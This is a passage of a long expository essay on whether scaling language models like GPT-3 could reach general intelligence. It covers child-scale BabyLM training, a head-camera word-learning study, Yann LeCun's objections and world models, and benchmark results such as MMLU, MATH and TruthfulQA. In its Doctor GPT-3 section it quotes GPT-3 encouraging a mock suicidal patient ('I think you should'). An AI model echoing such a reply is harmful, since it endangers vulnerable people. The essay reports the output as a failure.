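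The most sweeping reply is that a machine might become intelligent without learning like a child, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. On this view, GPT-3 is a poor model of the child, but that doesn't matter. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from the ratio alone that machines of this kind can't be intelligent. However, it gives no reason to expect that they will be, since many early flying machines that were unlike birds failed to fly.

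### Models on a child's ration

Warstadt and Bowman explain why, in such an experiment, a model's success on a small amount of text would tell researchers more than its failure. To test whether a learner must hear sentences with three nested clauses before it can spot an error in one, researchers could remove all such sentences from a model's training text. If the model still spots the errors, and has no other advantage over a child, then children probably don't need those sentences either. If it fails, the cause may be the missing sentences, or it may be that the model cannot see, has no body and has nobody to talk to.

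The BLiMP test has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences covering 12 areas of grammar. In each pair, only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained on about 30 billion words, came within two percentage points of human scores in six areas. Versions trained on 100 million words managed this in at most two areas, and those trained on 10 million in one. So the extra text improved grammar as well as general knowledge. Written text is also easier to learn from than sound in some ways, because it comes with spaces and punctuation. The best models trained on audio scored only 58 per cent on a spoken version of the test.

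In 2023 a group that included Warstadt and Linzen started BabyLM, a yearly competition much like the one Linzen had proposed. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a harder track. They may choose their own text or use a collection that the organisers provide. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the collection contains about 29 million words of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Wikipedia's simplified edition and 9 million of adult dialogue. The first round drew more than 30 entries. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap that the competition was meant to close at three or four orders of magnitude, which agrees with the table above.

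Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared the best entries and some related models. These are the main scores on BLiMP:

| Learner | Words of text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | – | about 90% |
| 20 people's answers combined | – | 96% |

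GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both by predicting the next token, as GPT-3 does, and by filling in missing ones. It beat the older GPT-2 design with a tenth of the text. Neural networks can therefore learn grammar from less text than they need with GPT-3's method of only predicting the next token. Results in Chinese were similar. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the top two of 18 teams overall used BERT-type models, though a GPT-type model came third.

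An 86 per cent score from 100 million words is impressive beside GPT-3's 225 billion, and it supports the reply that much of GPT-3's text taught it things other than grammar. But the score overstates how efficiently the models learn, for two reasons. They train on the same text many times, up to ten under the current rules and without any limit in the first two rounds, while a child hears each sentence once. Also, a third of GPT-BERT's text came from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages written by a much larger language model. The enormous amount of text that model learned from does not count towards the limit.

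The models also do worst on the parts of grammar where linguists find children most impressive, such as forming questions. To turn "The dog that is barking has eaten" into a question, a speaker moves "has", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the dog that barking has eaten?" Children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is right, yet they learn it. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children did not follow the right rule, and that other small models hardly beat chance on questions even with 50 million words. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing at most about 50 million words.

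Bazin and colleagues don't think this proves Noam Chomsky's long-held view that people are born with knowledge of grammar. They conclude only that the models have not yet disproved it. A text-only model lacks so many of a child's advantages that its failure can't settle what a child must be born with.

### Adding what the child has

The obvious next step is to give the models some of those advantages, and so far the results have been disappointing.

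Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children. A GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of it got the same BLiMP score as one trained on as much Wikipedia text. Many BabyLM entrants ordered their text from simple to complex, roughly the order of a child's experience, and this didn't reliably help either. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models and children work differently. Another possibility is that transcripts leave out what makes talking to a child useful, such as pointing and looking. In that case the experiments tested the words without the joint attention, and Bender and Koller would have expected the words alone to make little difference.

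Adding images to the training text hasn't helped much. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a collection of text with images, but no image-and-text entry that year did better than the organisers' basic models. Most images in such collections come with captions, which are an unusual sample of language, and a still photograph conveys much less than being in a kitchen while someone cooks.

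In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a small model could learn from a larger one that corrected or scored its writing. One project, *Once Upon a Time* (2025), had a small model write stories and an eight-billion-parameter model mark them, which is very different from a parent noticing what a toddler is looking at. In another, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models learned from dialogue and then from rewards inspired by child development. Their best score on BLiMP was 56 per cent, close to guessing, while the organisers' basic model scored 72 per cent. They were better than the basic model at keeping track of which objects were in which box. No entry in the interaction track beat the best models trained on text alone.

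For the 2026 round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, therefore dropped the separate tracks for images and interaction, which had also attracted few entries, and allowed both methods in the main contest. They added a track in which one model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from a total of 100 million words. They also cleaned the official collection, because models trained on it had produced hate speech. Although the text was meant to be child-friendly, it contained more hate speech than the text used to train BERT.

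### Sixty-one hours with one child

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to a child's real experience by using recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

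Their model has one network for images and another for words, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more alike when a frame and an utterance occurred together, and less alike otherwise. The training data has no labels showing which object a word refers to. If "ball" often occurs when something round is in view, the lists for the word and the image should gradually become more alike.

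To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from the recordings and had it pick the frame that matched. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time over 22 words, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When they shuffled the recordings so that words no longer went with the right frames, the score fell to 26.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the model had learned from the pairing of words and sights. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only five points above the original 61.6.

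The model did much worse on new pictures of single objects against a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent across 64 words, while CLIP scored 99.4 per cent. The model beat chance on 58 of the words, so it had learned something general about them, but often not enough to recognise a bucket that didn't look like the child's own. Two-year-olds are much better at this, but they have had about a hundred times as much experience as the camera recorded, and they can handle objects as well as see them.

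Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the project, told Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. That seems right for a few dozen common nouns. The study doesn't test grammar, and its model received written words, so it never had to find them in a stream of sound. But the study does bear on how much experience of the world a learner of text needs to connect words to things. Sixty-one hours of ordinary family life were enough for at least some words, without anyone building in rules about what words can mean.

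### What the inefficiency limits

GPT-3 needed far more text than a child does, which is a good reason not to treat it as a model of the child. But this inefficiency supports a sceptic's claim that general intelligence was far off only if text runs out before the models are good enough, or if trained models are also inefficient at learning new tasks.

In 2020 Chollet predicted that text would run short, but Bazin and colleagues note that developers now typically train models on trillions of words, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3 processed, or more. By the measure in the table, language models have become even less like children while getting much better at almost everything. The supply of human writing is finite, though, and BabyLM offers some idea of what happens as it tightens. In the 2024 round, models improved when their developers trained them on the same text more times. The organisers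 limited this in 2025 because it favoured teams with more computing power, but large companies have plenty of that. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses the BabyLM setting to study another way of using more computation on the same words. Such methods can delay a shortage, though there must be a limit to what anyone can extract from a given text.

Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models with examples in a prompt, as OpenAI had tested GPT-3, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn that way. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that pick up patterns from a prompt formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is roughly 2 to 4 billion words, more than the 1 billion that BabyLM's larger track allows when repeated passes are counted, but only about 1 or 2 per cent of GPT-3's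 training. If so, GPT-3 acquired its few-shot ability by learning inefficiently on a very large scale. A model needs that much text only once, in training, and may then need only a few examples for each new task. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games, where it usually needed fewer moves than the median person, suggests how well a model can learn new tasks this way.

Language models help less with tasks that depend on knowledge that is neither in the training data nor short enough to put in a prompt. Most of the world's languages, for example, have little written text. Linzen remarked that if language technology learned as efficiently as Tsimane children, far fewer languages would count as short of data. A new employee similarly has to spend months learning undocumented habits from colleagues. For such tasks, the ability to learn from a few million words and people pointing at things would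 still be very useful.

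## October 2020: dismissals by leading deep learning researchers

On 27 October 2020, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on the site that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of models like GPT-3, as Robitzki reports in *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3*. LeCun was one of the main creators of deep learning. In the late 1980s he developed the convolutional network, a design that phones and cars still use to process images, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

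LeCun compared scaling up language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". Such aeroplanes might break altitude records, but reaching the Moon would take "a completely different approach". According to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020), he said that GPT-3 was entertaining and "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help", but that other methods were better at answering questions and holding conversations. In a passage quoted in Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, he said that GPT-3 appeared to have some background knowledge, because the statistics of text contain some, but called this knowledge "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality".

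LeCun claimed that GPT-3 did not understand the world and that larger models of the same kind would not either. He gave no date for general intelligence. He compared scaling up language models to building aeroplanes that set altitude records but can't reach the Moon, so higher test scores would not have counted against his claim. Engineers know that aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings and engines need air. Nobody in 2020 had a comparable theory of what text prediction cannot do, so the comparison illustrated LeCun's view without supporting it. As evidence, he cited a test by Nabla, a medical technology firm in Paris.

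### Doctor GPT-3

Two of LeCun's former Facebook colleagues had co-founded Nabla, and he had read drafts of its report. Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, in *Doctor GPT-3*, tried the model on six kinds of task:

| Task | What GPT-3 did |
|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | Offered 7 pm, forgetting that the patient had set a limit of 6 pm |
| Checking insurance | Found the $10 charge for an X-ray in a four-page table, but could not add up the charges for several examinations |
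| Mental health support | Encouraged a mock patient to commit suicide; in another conversation, suggested recycling more to relieve stress |
| Simplifying medical documents | Oversimplified dangerously and had trouble linking causes with consequences |
| Answering medical questions | Gave one right and one wrong answer, both fluent and without references |
| Diagnosis | Ignored a girl's fever and invented a rash; missed a blood clot in the lung |

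IndiaAI's *This bot actually suggests patients to kill themselves* (2020) quotes the model's reply to the suicidal patient as "I think you should." *GPT-3 is no MD*, an item in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-3 recommended stretching for the blood clot. The newsletter called GPT-3's output dazzling but unreliable when it had to be factually correct.

OpenAI had already listed diagnosis as an unsupported use of GPT-3. These failures are good reasons not to use it as a doctor, but they are much weaker evidence about the prospects of language models. Riera and colleagues show only one or two conversations for most tasks, and report neither scores nor the number of attempts. They write that existing symptom checkers seem a better option than GPT-3, but they did not test any on the same cases, so their test does not support LeCun's remark that other methods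 do better. They also show GPT-3 giving two opposite answers to the same input at a temperature of 0.9, so some of the other replies may have been due to chance.

The insurance failure is puzzling because the charges were small round numbers, such as $10 and $20, and GPT-3 had added two-digit numbers perfectly in OpenAI's tests. It probably failed because it had to find several numbers and add them in one step, or because of how the prompt was worded. Riera and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help much in healthcare, but they were more hopeful than LeCun was in his post. They expected language models to improve quickly and said Nabla was working on them.

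### How much of the world is in text?

LeCun had doubted the importance of language well before GPT-3. *Language is the next frontier* quotes him calling language "sort of an epiphenomenon" of human intelligence in a 2018 debate with Chris Manning, a Stanford researcher in language processing. He said researchers should start with the many parts of intelligence that have nothing to do with language. He was less consistent about what a language model's mistakes showed. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls that in 2019 LeCun played down a list of GPT-2's errors as trouble with mathematics, which nobody had trained the system to do. Marcus is not a neutral witness, having quarrelled with LeCun for years, but in 2020 LeCun cited a test in which GPT-3 failed to add up a bill.

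In a 2022 essay, LeCun and Jake Browning argued that language can express only a small part of what people and animals know, citing IKEA's assembly instructions, which use only pictures. They concluded that a system trained only on language would never approach human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe", as The Decoder reports.

LeCun put numbers on this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* excerpts. He compared the text used to train a large model with what reaches a child's eyes by the age of four:

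text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

The child receives roughly 50 times as much data as the model, and about 2,000 times as much as GPT-3's 570 gigabytes. But the highlights' author found another estimate, that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which would reduce the factor of 50 to about 5. Bytes are also a poor measure of learning, because a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about as many as one who watches somebody cook.

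LeCun's argument rests partly on the byte count, but also on the fact that people rarely write down what everyone knows from handling things. That is why Lacker had asked GPT-3 whether a toaster is heavier than a pencil. LeCun also asks for less than Bender and Koller, who wanted data connected with what speakers intend. He wants contact with some environment, which he accepts could be simulated.

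### When each token can go wrong

In the same interview, LeCun argued that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go astray in a long answer. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and that no later token can bring it back. The first token is fine with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, the first two are both fine with probability (1 − e)², and all n tokens with probability

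P = (1 − e)ⁿ

This falls exponentially with length:

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On this model, a program whose answers become ten times longer must make errors a tenth as often to stay as reliable.

The algebra is correct, but LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Suppose a model understands nine questions out of ten and answers those without error, but on the tenth each token has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The average error rate is 1 per cent per token, so the formula predicts that 0.004 per cent of 1,000-token answers will be entirely correct. In this example, 90 per cent would be. Errors in text plausibly cluster like this, because a model that has set up a problem correctly is more likely to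 get the next line right.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the model notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the probability of ending up with none becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If a model gets 1 per cent of tokens wrong and repairs 99 per cent of those errors, a 1,000-token answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. The training text of a base model like GPT-3 had few examples of self-correction, since most published text omits its author's abandoned attempts. But even GPT-3 occasionally corrected itself, as when it wrote the line correcting "Hawking" about the cookies.

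A program can also produce many answers and keep one that passes a check. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error, a 300-token answer is right only 5 per cent of the time, but a hundred independent attempts will include at least one right answer 99 per cent of the time. This requires a reliable check, which exists for many computer programs and mathematical proofs but not for marriage advice. The simple formula predicts failure in long proofs, because one false step can ruin everything after it. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026 shows that language models can overcome this problem.

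LeCun had another objection, which depends less on probability. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot do more for a difficult one. This describes GPT-3 well when it has to answer at once. However, a model that writes out intermediate steps does more computation because it produces more tokens, and reasoning models do this on a large scale.

### Predicting what matters

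LeCun's alternative came from his failure, over about ten years, to teach networks how the world works by having them predict the next frames of a video. As a camera pans across a room, a network may predict that a wall and a sofa will come into view, but it can't predict the pattern of the carpet. A text model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do something similar for all possible video frames.

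In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a senior Google executive, LeCun explains his solution, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns visual input into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses that list to predict the list for what comes next. Training brings the predicted and actual lists closer together. Because the system never has to reproduce the picture, the encoder can leave out details such as the carpet. But it could also leave out everything and give the same list for every scene, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Training therefore also has to make the encoder keep as much information as possible.

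If the predictor also takes an action as input, it becomes what LeCun calls a world model:

next state = f(current state, action)

A system with such a model can predict the results of different sequences of actions and choose one that leads to its goal. Long plans need several levels of detail. Someone travelling from New York to Paris first plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, and only later thinks about standing up from a chair. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to find the right levels for itself.

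The difficulty with video is real, and it supports LeCun's case for JEPA. It is less relevant to GPT-3, because the simple method that failed on video worked on text, which LeCun told Manyika had surprised him. In 2024 he predicted that systems able to plan their answers would have a very different blueprint from models that write token by token. OpenAI's o3, announced that December, still wrote its reasoning as tokens. He and Manyika also discuss systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best, which LeCun calls "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). That description is reasonable and consistent with his claim that scale alone would not be enough, but it gives no reason to think that general intelligence was far off, since the additions took only a few years.

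A language model can build its own world model. In Zeng and colleagues' software, models wrote programs to capture the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. These programs fit LeCun's definition of a world model, though a grid of coloured cells is much simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen.

### LeCun in 2026

According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, after 12 years. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop world models and raised more than $1 billion for it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." He complained that almost none of the AI agents then popular could predict the results of their actions.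 In 2024 he had thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. At Brown he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards it.

Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that LeCun repeated at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of actions. He also said that current AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. New mathematics is hard to reconcile with his and Browning's earlier claim that language models were doomed to a "shallow understanding". His case is stronger for physical skills, which success in mathematics does not address. In 2024 he asked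 why no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher like a ten-year-old.

In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus agrees with LeCun about language models but doubts that JEPA will succeed, because he thinks a world model must contain explicit facts about time, space, causes and people that a program can look up.

### Hinton, Bengio and the other laboratories

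Hinton greeted GPT-3 with a joke, which Gwern quotes. He wrote that extrapolating its "spectacular performance" suggested that the answer to "life, the universe and everything" was 4.398 trillion parameters. That number is 2 to the power of 42, the answer given in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Hinton was evidently impressed, but he was not making a forecast. Bengio had argued in a December 2019 lecture that larger networks and data sets would not be enough for deliberate reasoning, which put him closer to LeCun than to OpenAI.

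The believers in scale included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both senior contributors to the GPT-3 paper. In 2019 Sutskever had said that such systems, given enough computing power and data, "will do amazing things". Gwern thought DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence and can then enlarge it. Gwern was an outsider, but the laboratories' behaviour fitted this reading. On 26 October 2020, the day before LeCun's post, Gwern noted that nobody else had built a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. Companies that could easily have afforded a larger model evidently did not think building one was urgent.

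In May 2023 Hinton said he no longer expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason was that GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any person with roughly a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so perhaps its way of learning was better. This almost reverses the argument from children's efficiency, since children have far more connections to learn with.

Bengio signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In an exchange with LeCun, reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Bengio's accompanying statement that not even leading experts could be "absolutely certain" that nobody would use such tools in catastrophic ways. A tool can be dangerous without understanding anything, so the statement does not by itself show that Bengio had changed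 his mind about scale. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, observes that by October 2026 LeCun was the only one of the three prizewinners not deeply worried about AI.

### What an expert's dismissal is worth

Gwern had a harsh explanation for the dismissals. Most AI researchers, he argued, had no model of how progress happens, and would have made the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If so, those statements are worthless as evidence about it. A dismissal should change the odds that scaling works by the factor

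P(dismissal if scaling works) ÷ P(dismissal if scaling fails)

If 90 per cent of experts would dismiss GPT-3 whether or not scaling works, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If only 60 per cent would dismiss it when scaling works, compared with 90 per cent when it doesn't, the factor is two thirds, and someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 40.

LeCun's record partly fits the charge. He had much the same low opinion of language as a route to intelligence in 2018, 2020 and 2026, although language models changed enormously over that time. Gwern challenged sceptics to name the task or the number that would convince them, and LeCun did neither in his 2020 post. But Hinton did change his mind, so he was not just reciting a fixed opinion, and his earlier caution was probably somewhat informative. Gwern had also been wrong about scale, expecting its benefits to tail off at around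 100 billion parameters.

The writer who compiled highlights of the interview disagreed with LeCun on several points but came away less certain, and asked readers who hadn't become less certain, "what do you know that LeCun doesn't?" The question is fair, because ten years of failed experiments with video taught LeCun things that no reader of GPT-3's short stories could know. However, LeCun told Manyika that he had never been particularly interested in language processing, so his experience was most relevant to a different problem. He also gave reasons that others can check without relying on his reputation. His argument from the difficulty of predicting video holds up well, his byte count is doubtful, and his error formula fails without the assumption that he himself called very strong.

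Money is a poor explanation for his opinion, though he worked for one of OpenAI's competitors in 2020 and now runs a company that depends on investors sharing his doubts. He already held the same view in 2018, before GPT-3 existed. Sutskever and Amodei had at least as much to gain from the opposite view, and they also held it before GPT-3.

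## 2020 to 2021: controlled tests of GPT-3's knowledge and reasoning

A few conversations with a model can't show how often it is right. Researchers who wanted to know that needed hundreds or thousands of questions, and the scores that guesswork and people would get on them. Several groups published such tests in 2020 and 2021. These are GPT-3's best scores without any further training:

| Test | Guessing | People | GPT-3 |
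|---|---|---|---|
| Words in context | 50% | about 80% | 49% |
| Adversarial inference, round 3 | 33% | – | 40% |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 50% | 94% | 78% |
| 57 academic subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 34.5% (crowd workers), about 90% (experts, estimated) | 44% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | near 0% | 40–90% | 5% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | – | 94% | 58% |

### Comparing two sentences

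Two of GPT-3's worst results came from the sentence-comparison tasks in OpenAI's own paper. In the words-in-context task, the model had to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings and none worked well, which is better evidence of a missing ability than failure with a single wording would be. However, a version of BERT, a far smaller model that also learned from text, scored 70 per cent after training on examples of the task. GPT-3's failure therefore doesn't show that text lacks the necessary information.

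In the adversarial inference test, the model decides whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The test's creators built it in three rounds, picking examples that had fooled earlier models. Every smaller version of GPT-3 scored about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. The full model scored 40 per cent in the third round, too far above chance to be luck, but only 34 per cent in the second. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports that a model with 137 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, scored 47 per cent in the third round without being shown any examples, after further training to follow instructions.

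### Fifty-seven subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, later known as MMLU, of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored higher than online crowd workers with no special training, but far lower than the estimated level for experts. That estimate used top candidates' results in real examinations where these were available, and guesses elsewhere.

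The three smaller versions of GPT-3 in the study, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 25 and 26 per cent, no better than guessing. Size made little difference among these three, but the full model scored 44 per cent. A model with only 11 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to answer questions, scored 49 per cent, so increasing size was not the only way to raise scores.

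GPT-3's knowledge was oddly uneven. It scored 69 per cent on US foreign policy but 26 per cent on college chemistry, and it did much better on college medicine (47 per cent) than on elementary mathematics (30 per cent). It could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In one question it gave the number of chromosomes in a human body cell as 23, with 97.5 per cent confidence, when the correct number is 46, in 23 pairs. These results support the sceptics' complaint that users could not tell GPT-3's good answers from its bad ones.

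Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that making models larger would be enough, partly because people write little about specialised subjects. In March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, close to the estimated expert level. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so readers can't tell from the score how much of the gain came from scale. Developers later moved to harder tests because the leading models' scores had bunched near the top.

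### A forecast of 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested language models on high-school competition problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, made up of one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. A model has to write the exact answer, so guessing hardly helps. With eight solved problems in its prompt, GPT-3 got 5.2 per cent of the test right.

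For comparison, six university students each tried 20 problems in one hour without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved eight, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

Larger models barely did better. After extra training on mathematics, GPT-2 scored 5.4 per cent with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. That is about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At this rate, getting from 6.9 to 40 per cent would take about 26 more tenfold increases:

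1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

This matches the figure Hendrycks and colleagues gave. They concluded that strong mathematical reasoning would probably need new algorithms. But Google's Minerva scored 50 per cent in June 2022 with 540 billion parameters. Google trained it further on mathematical and scientific text, prompted it to write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers.

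The forecast depended on the trend continuing, and Minerva broke the trend. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that the field needed more than size, but this was a poor guide to how long progress would take. In their own experiments, extra training on mathematics had already improved scores about as much as making a model 130 times larger. Having GPT-2 write out its steps lowered its score from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent, perhaps because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. They expected writing out steps to help once models became more reliable, and this later happened with reasoning models.

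### When larger models were less truthful

Larger models usually did worse on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or misconception. A model that imitates web text better should repeat such errors more often. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the full GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a version with 350 million parameters answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

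The test penalised only false statements, so the smaller model's answer counted as truthful, as would "No comment". Small models could therefore score well by saying little. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful 58 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87 per cent for the person who took the test.

Larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where they could not evade the question, so evasive answers do not explain the whole pattern. They did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording, so misconceptions seem to have caused the decline.

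For about half the test, Lin and colleagues had dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, much as Marcus and Davis had dropped stories. The 58 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how truthful GPT-3 was in general. The filter also put the full GPT-3 at a disadvantage against its smaller versions. But truthfulness also declined with size in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that Lin and colleagues had not used to filter questions.

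The TruthfulQA results from Lin and colleagues are some of the strongest evidence from the period against relying on scale alone. They fit Julian Michael's point that predicting text does not in itself reward truth. Lin and colleagues recommended training models to do something other than imitate text, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 later supported this. Before training on human ratings, GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it did much better.

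### Common sense without the question

Some of GPT-3's best results were harder to interpret. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, a model picks the better of two ways to do a household task. GPT-3 scored 83 per cent, above the previous record of 79 per cent, but Brown and colleagues warned that GPT-3's training data might have included some of the test.

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) found another reason for caution. They tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, rather than GPT-3. They first gave it each question with the possible answers, and then only the answers, from which it picked the most probable.

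| Test | Guessing | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA (household tasks) | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa (people's feelings and motives) | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

On PIQA, showing the larger model the question raised its score by only about seven points. The gain was the same for a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, so the larger model scored higher only because it was better at picking answers without the question. GPT-3's PIQA score may also depend heavily on this shortcut. But the comparison somewhat understates the models' common sense, because it can take common sense to recognize that an answer is absurd whatever the question was.

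WinoGrande gives more support to the view that larger models reason better. The answer options alone give almost no clue to which is correct, yet Gopher's score rose from 58 per cent with 1.3 billion parameters to 65 per cent with 7 billion and 71 per cent with 280 billion. GPT-3's score on the same test also rose fairly smoothly with size.

Hoffmann and colleagues also showed how much a score can depend on the method of testing. They raised the 7-billion-parameter model's HellaSwag score from 51 to 71 per cent by changing only the wording of the questions and the way they calculated which answer the model preferred. That increase is larger than the one Gopher gained from having 40 times as many parameters.

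They extended the trend across six model sizes and estimated that matching people would take at least 1.4 trillion parameters on HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion on the other three tests. They suggested that images, physical experience or direct teaching of common sense might be more efficient. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, about as well as people, and 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, below the human score. Since GPT-4's size is unknown, these results don't directly test the forecast.

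### Letter puzzles and a shuffled alphabet

Puzzles with made-up material leave less room for memorised answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy at the Santa Fe Institute, describes one kind in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). If abc changes to abd, what does ppqqrrss change to? The rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" fits the example and gives ppqqrrst. But someone who notices that each pair plays the role of a single letter will change the last pair and answer ppqqrrtt. Douglas Hofstadter invented these puzzles to show on a small scale how people apply an old idea to a new situation.

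Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles of this kind to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times those of the students. It also beat the average of 40 students on grids of digits modelled on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test, although one student solved every grid. Webb and colleagues invented the grids for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them.

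The students were clearly better than GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories had the same chain of causes as a third. When the stories were about different subjects, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing. It also failed at a practical problem that psychologists had given to children, moving gumballs into a bowl out of reach using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. GPT-3 could match the problem to a similar story about a genie, but its plans made no mechanical sense.

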